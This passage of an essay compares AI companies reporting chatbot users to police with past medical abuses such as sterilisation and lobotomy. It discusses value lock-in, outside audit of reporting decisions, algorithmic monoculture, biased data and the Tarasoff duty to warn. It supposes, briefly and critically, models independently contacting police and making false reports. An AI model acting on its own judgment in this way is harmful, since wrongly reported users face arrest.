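A good reason not to make consent the test at all is that a woman's safety should not depend on whether her former partner accepts monitoring, just as homeowners don't need burglars' consent to install alarms. If consent is not the test, companies and governments should justify monitoring as a restriction on liberty, with clear limits and a way to challenge it, rather than rely on terms of service that hardly anyone reads. Harry Sharp also defended his operations by pointing to his patients' consent.

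### Mistaken categories and value lock-in

Alan Turing and the Soviet dissidents were drugged for behaviour that should not have been treated at all, so more accurate diagnosis would not have protected them. In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (2015), the philosopher Evan Williams argued that nearly every past society did serious wrong without recognising it, so ours probably does too. A model that learns from today's laws and writing will learn our mistaken ideas of harmful behaviour along with the sound ones. It could then enforce the mistaken ones far more consistently than the British police of 1952, who never found out about most of the men they could have arrested for homosexual acts.

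Threats to kill are a much safer category to act on than sexual conduct or political opinion. Hardly anyone expects a later generation to approve of murdering a former girlfriend, and OpenAI reserves this kind of police referral for credible risks of harm to others. That is a strong reason to keep the category narrow. But a company could widen its categories, as German courts did with "feeblemindedness". OpenAI's rules for closing accounts already cover "illicit activity", which depends on the law, and dozens of countries still treat sex between men as a crime.

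In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill worries about value lock-in, an event that makes one set of values persist for an extremely long time. He points out that slavery was widely accepted for most of recorded history, and that its abolition was not inevitable. If advanced AI had let an earlier society enforce its values indefinitely, later people might never have been able to correct them. MacAskill therefore wants to preserve a variety of moral views and delay irreversible decisions.

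Lock-in could also happen gradually. Tianyi Qiu and colleagues proposed in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that models learn people's beliefs, repeat them to users and then learn from what those users write. In usage data from OpenAI's GPT models, they found that the diversity of ideas fell after new versions came out. This fits the hypothesis, but people may have begun using the newer models for different tasks.

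Indiana's sterilisation law outlived its scientific support by decades, but anybody could read it and legislators could repeal it. A mistaken category inside a trained model is harder to find. Telling models to follow instructions does not remove the problem, because the people who write the instructions share the blind spots of their time. It would help to have someone outside the company read appeals against the model's decisions and look for whole groups of people who keep objecting.

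### Who approves the decision

Ernst Rodin set up both committees that approved his Detroit operation. AI companies similarly write the rules, train the reviewers, decide the cases and choose the experts who advise them. OpenAI consults psychologists, psychiatrists, and specialists in civil liberties and law enforcement, but it has not disclosed how often their advice changes a decision.

Internal review has clear advantages when time is short. No court could examine every flagged conversation, and someone might die during a week's wait for a hearing. Outside bodies can also be badly wrong, as the US Supreme Court was when it upheld Carrie Buck's sterilisation.

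Company staff could reasonably decide urgent cases, while an outside body set the threshold for reporting in advance and audited a sample of decisions afterwards. The auditors would need to look for both unnecessary reports and missed threats. A company that fears another lawsuit like British Columbia's has a reason to report too many people, much as officials who feared headlines about released patients had a reason to detain too many.

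### One model everywhere

Doctors and governments disagreed about nearly all the medical treatments. Britain rejected sterilisation while American states practised it, and the Soviet Union banned lobotomy around the time its use peaked in the United States. These differences protected people in some places and gave critics examples to cite. If everybody relies on one AI model, it can make the same mistake everywhere at once.

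Computer scientists have studied this problem as algorithmic monoculture. In 2021 Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed mathematically that employers who all use the same hiring algorithm can choose worse workers overall, even if the algorithm is more accurate than any employer's own method. In 2022 Rishi Bommasani and colleagues examined a related harm, in which every system rejects the same person. Suppose five companies each wrongly ban 1% of their users. Someone who uses all five has about a one in ten billion chance of losing every account if the companies' errors are independent, but a one in a hundred chance if they share one model.

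But variety also does harm. Howard Dully's stepmother kept asking doctors until she found Walter Freeman, who was willing to operate. In 2016 the philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse. If any one of many people can act alone, the person who most overestimates the benefit is likely to act, so the action happens more often than it should. Ten different models that could each contact the police would probably make more false reports in total than one model. A developer can also correct a single model for every user within days.

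Both arguments can be right, because judging a case and acting on it are separate steps. Several independently built models could assess the same threat, and staff could treat disagreement among them as a reason to investigate further before calling the police. This would catch errors made by only one model, but not errors that all of them learned from similar data.

### Where the comparison fails

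AI systems also differ from the doctors in ways that could prevent some of the old mistakes. For example, a company can record everything its software flags, what the reviewers see and what they decide, whereas historians still cannot tell how many men Sharp sterilised. These records are a safeguard only if someone independent can read them.

Developers can run randomised trials far more easily than surgeons could. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* describes tools the company released in November 2026 that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. A company could randomly assign users different versions of the message such a tool shows and measure which users go on to seek help. It would be harder to justify deciding at random whether to tell the police about someone who seemed about to kill.

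Police responses can be tested, though. In Minneapolis in the early 1980s, the criminologists Lawrence Sherman and Richard Berk randomly chose whether officers would arrest the suspect, give advice or send him away in 314 cases of less serious domestic assault. Over the next six months, police records showed new violence by 10% of those arrested, 19% of those advised and 24% of those sent away. Trials in five other places gave conflicting results, and arrest seemed to make some unemployed suspects more violent. AI developers should therefore not assume that a result from one city applies everywhere.

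Rolling back a faulty model does not undo an arrest it has already caused, but it prevents further ones. By contrast, no surgeon could have restored Leonard Kille's brain. A model also has no career or past operations to defend, as a surgeon does, but its developer has a reputation and customers to protect and lawsuits to worry about, and the developer decides whether to admit that the model is faulty.

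Biased data are the most serious weakness that AI shares with the earlier practices. In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac fed police records of drug crime in Oakland, California, into a predictive policing program. The program would have sent officers mainly to poorer areas with many Black residents, although survey data suggested that drug use was spread much more evenly across the city. The extra patrols would probably have led to more arrests in those areas, which would have entered the records as further evidence of crime there. The eugenicists' family trees had a similar flaw, because officials and charities had written far more about poor families than about rich ones.

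### The victims of inaction

Most of these cautions favour restraint, but people also die when nobody acts. American courts faced this problem in therapy long before chatbots existed. In August 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist could have identified her as Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police questioned Poddar and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and Poddar killed her two months later. In 1976 the California Supreme Court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people their patients threaten.

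In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states with and without a mandatory duty to warn, and estimated that the duty raised homicides by about 5%, possibly because patients stopped confiding in therapists or therapists avoided violent patients. An effect this large is hard to believe, since few killers are in therapy, and the states may have differed in other ways. But chatbot users could also become more secretive. A man who knows that OpenAI may report him can keep his plans to himself, or run an open model on his own computer, where no company reads what he types.

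Tarasoff's death also shows that a report to the police can be useless if nobody warns the possible victim. The psychologist told the campus police, who thought Poddar seemed rational. In Florida, the officers went to see the woman, and she could show them what the man had been sending her. Warning a possible victim lets her take precautions and does not require the police to detain anyone, though it will sometimes frighten people for no reason.
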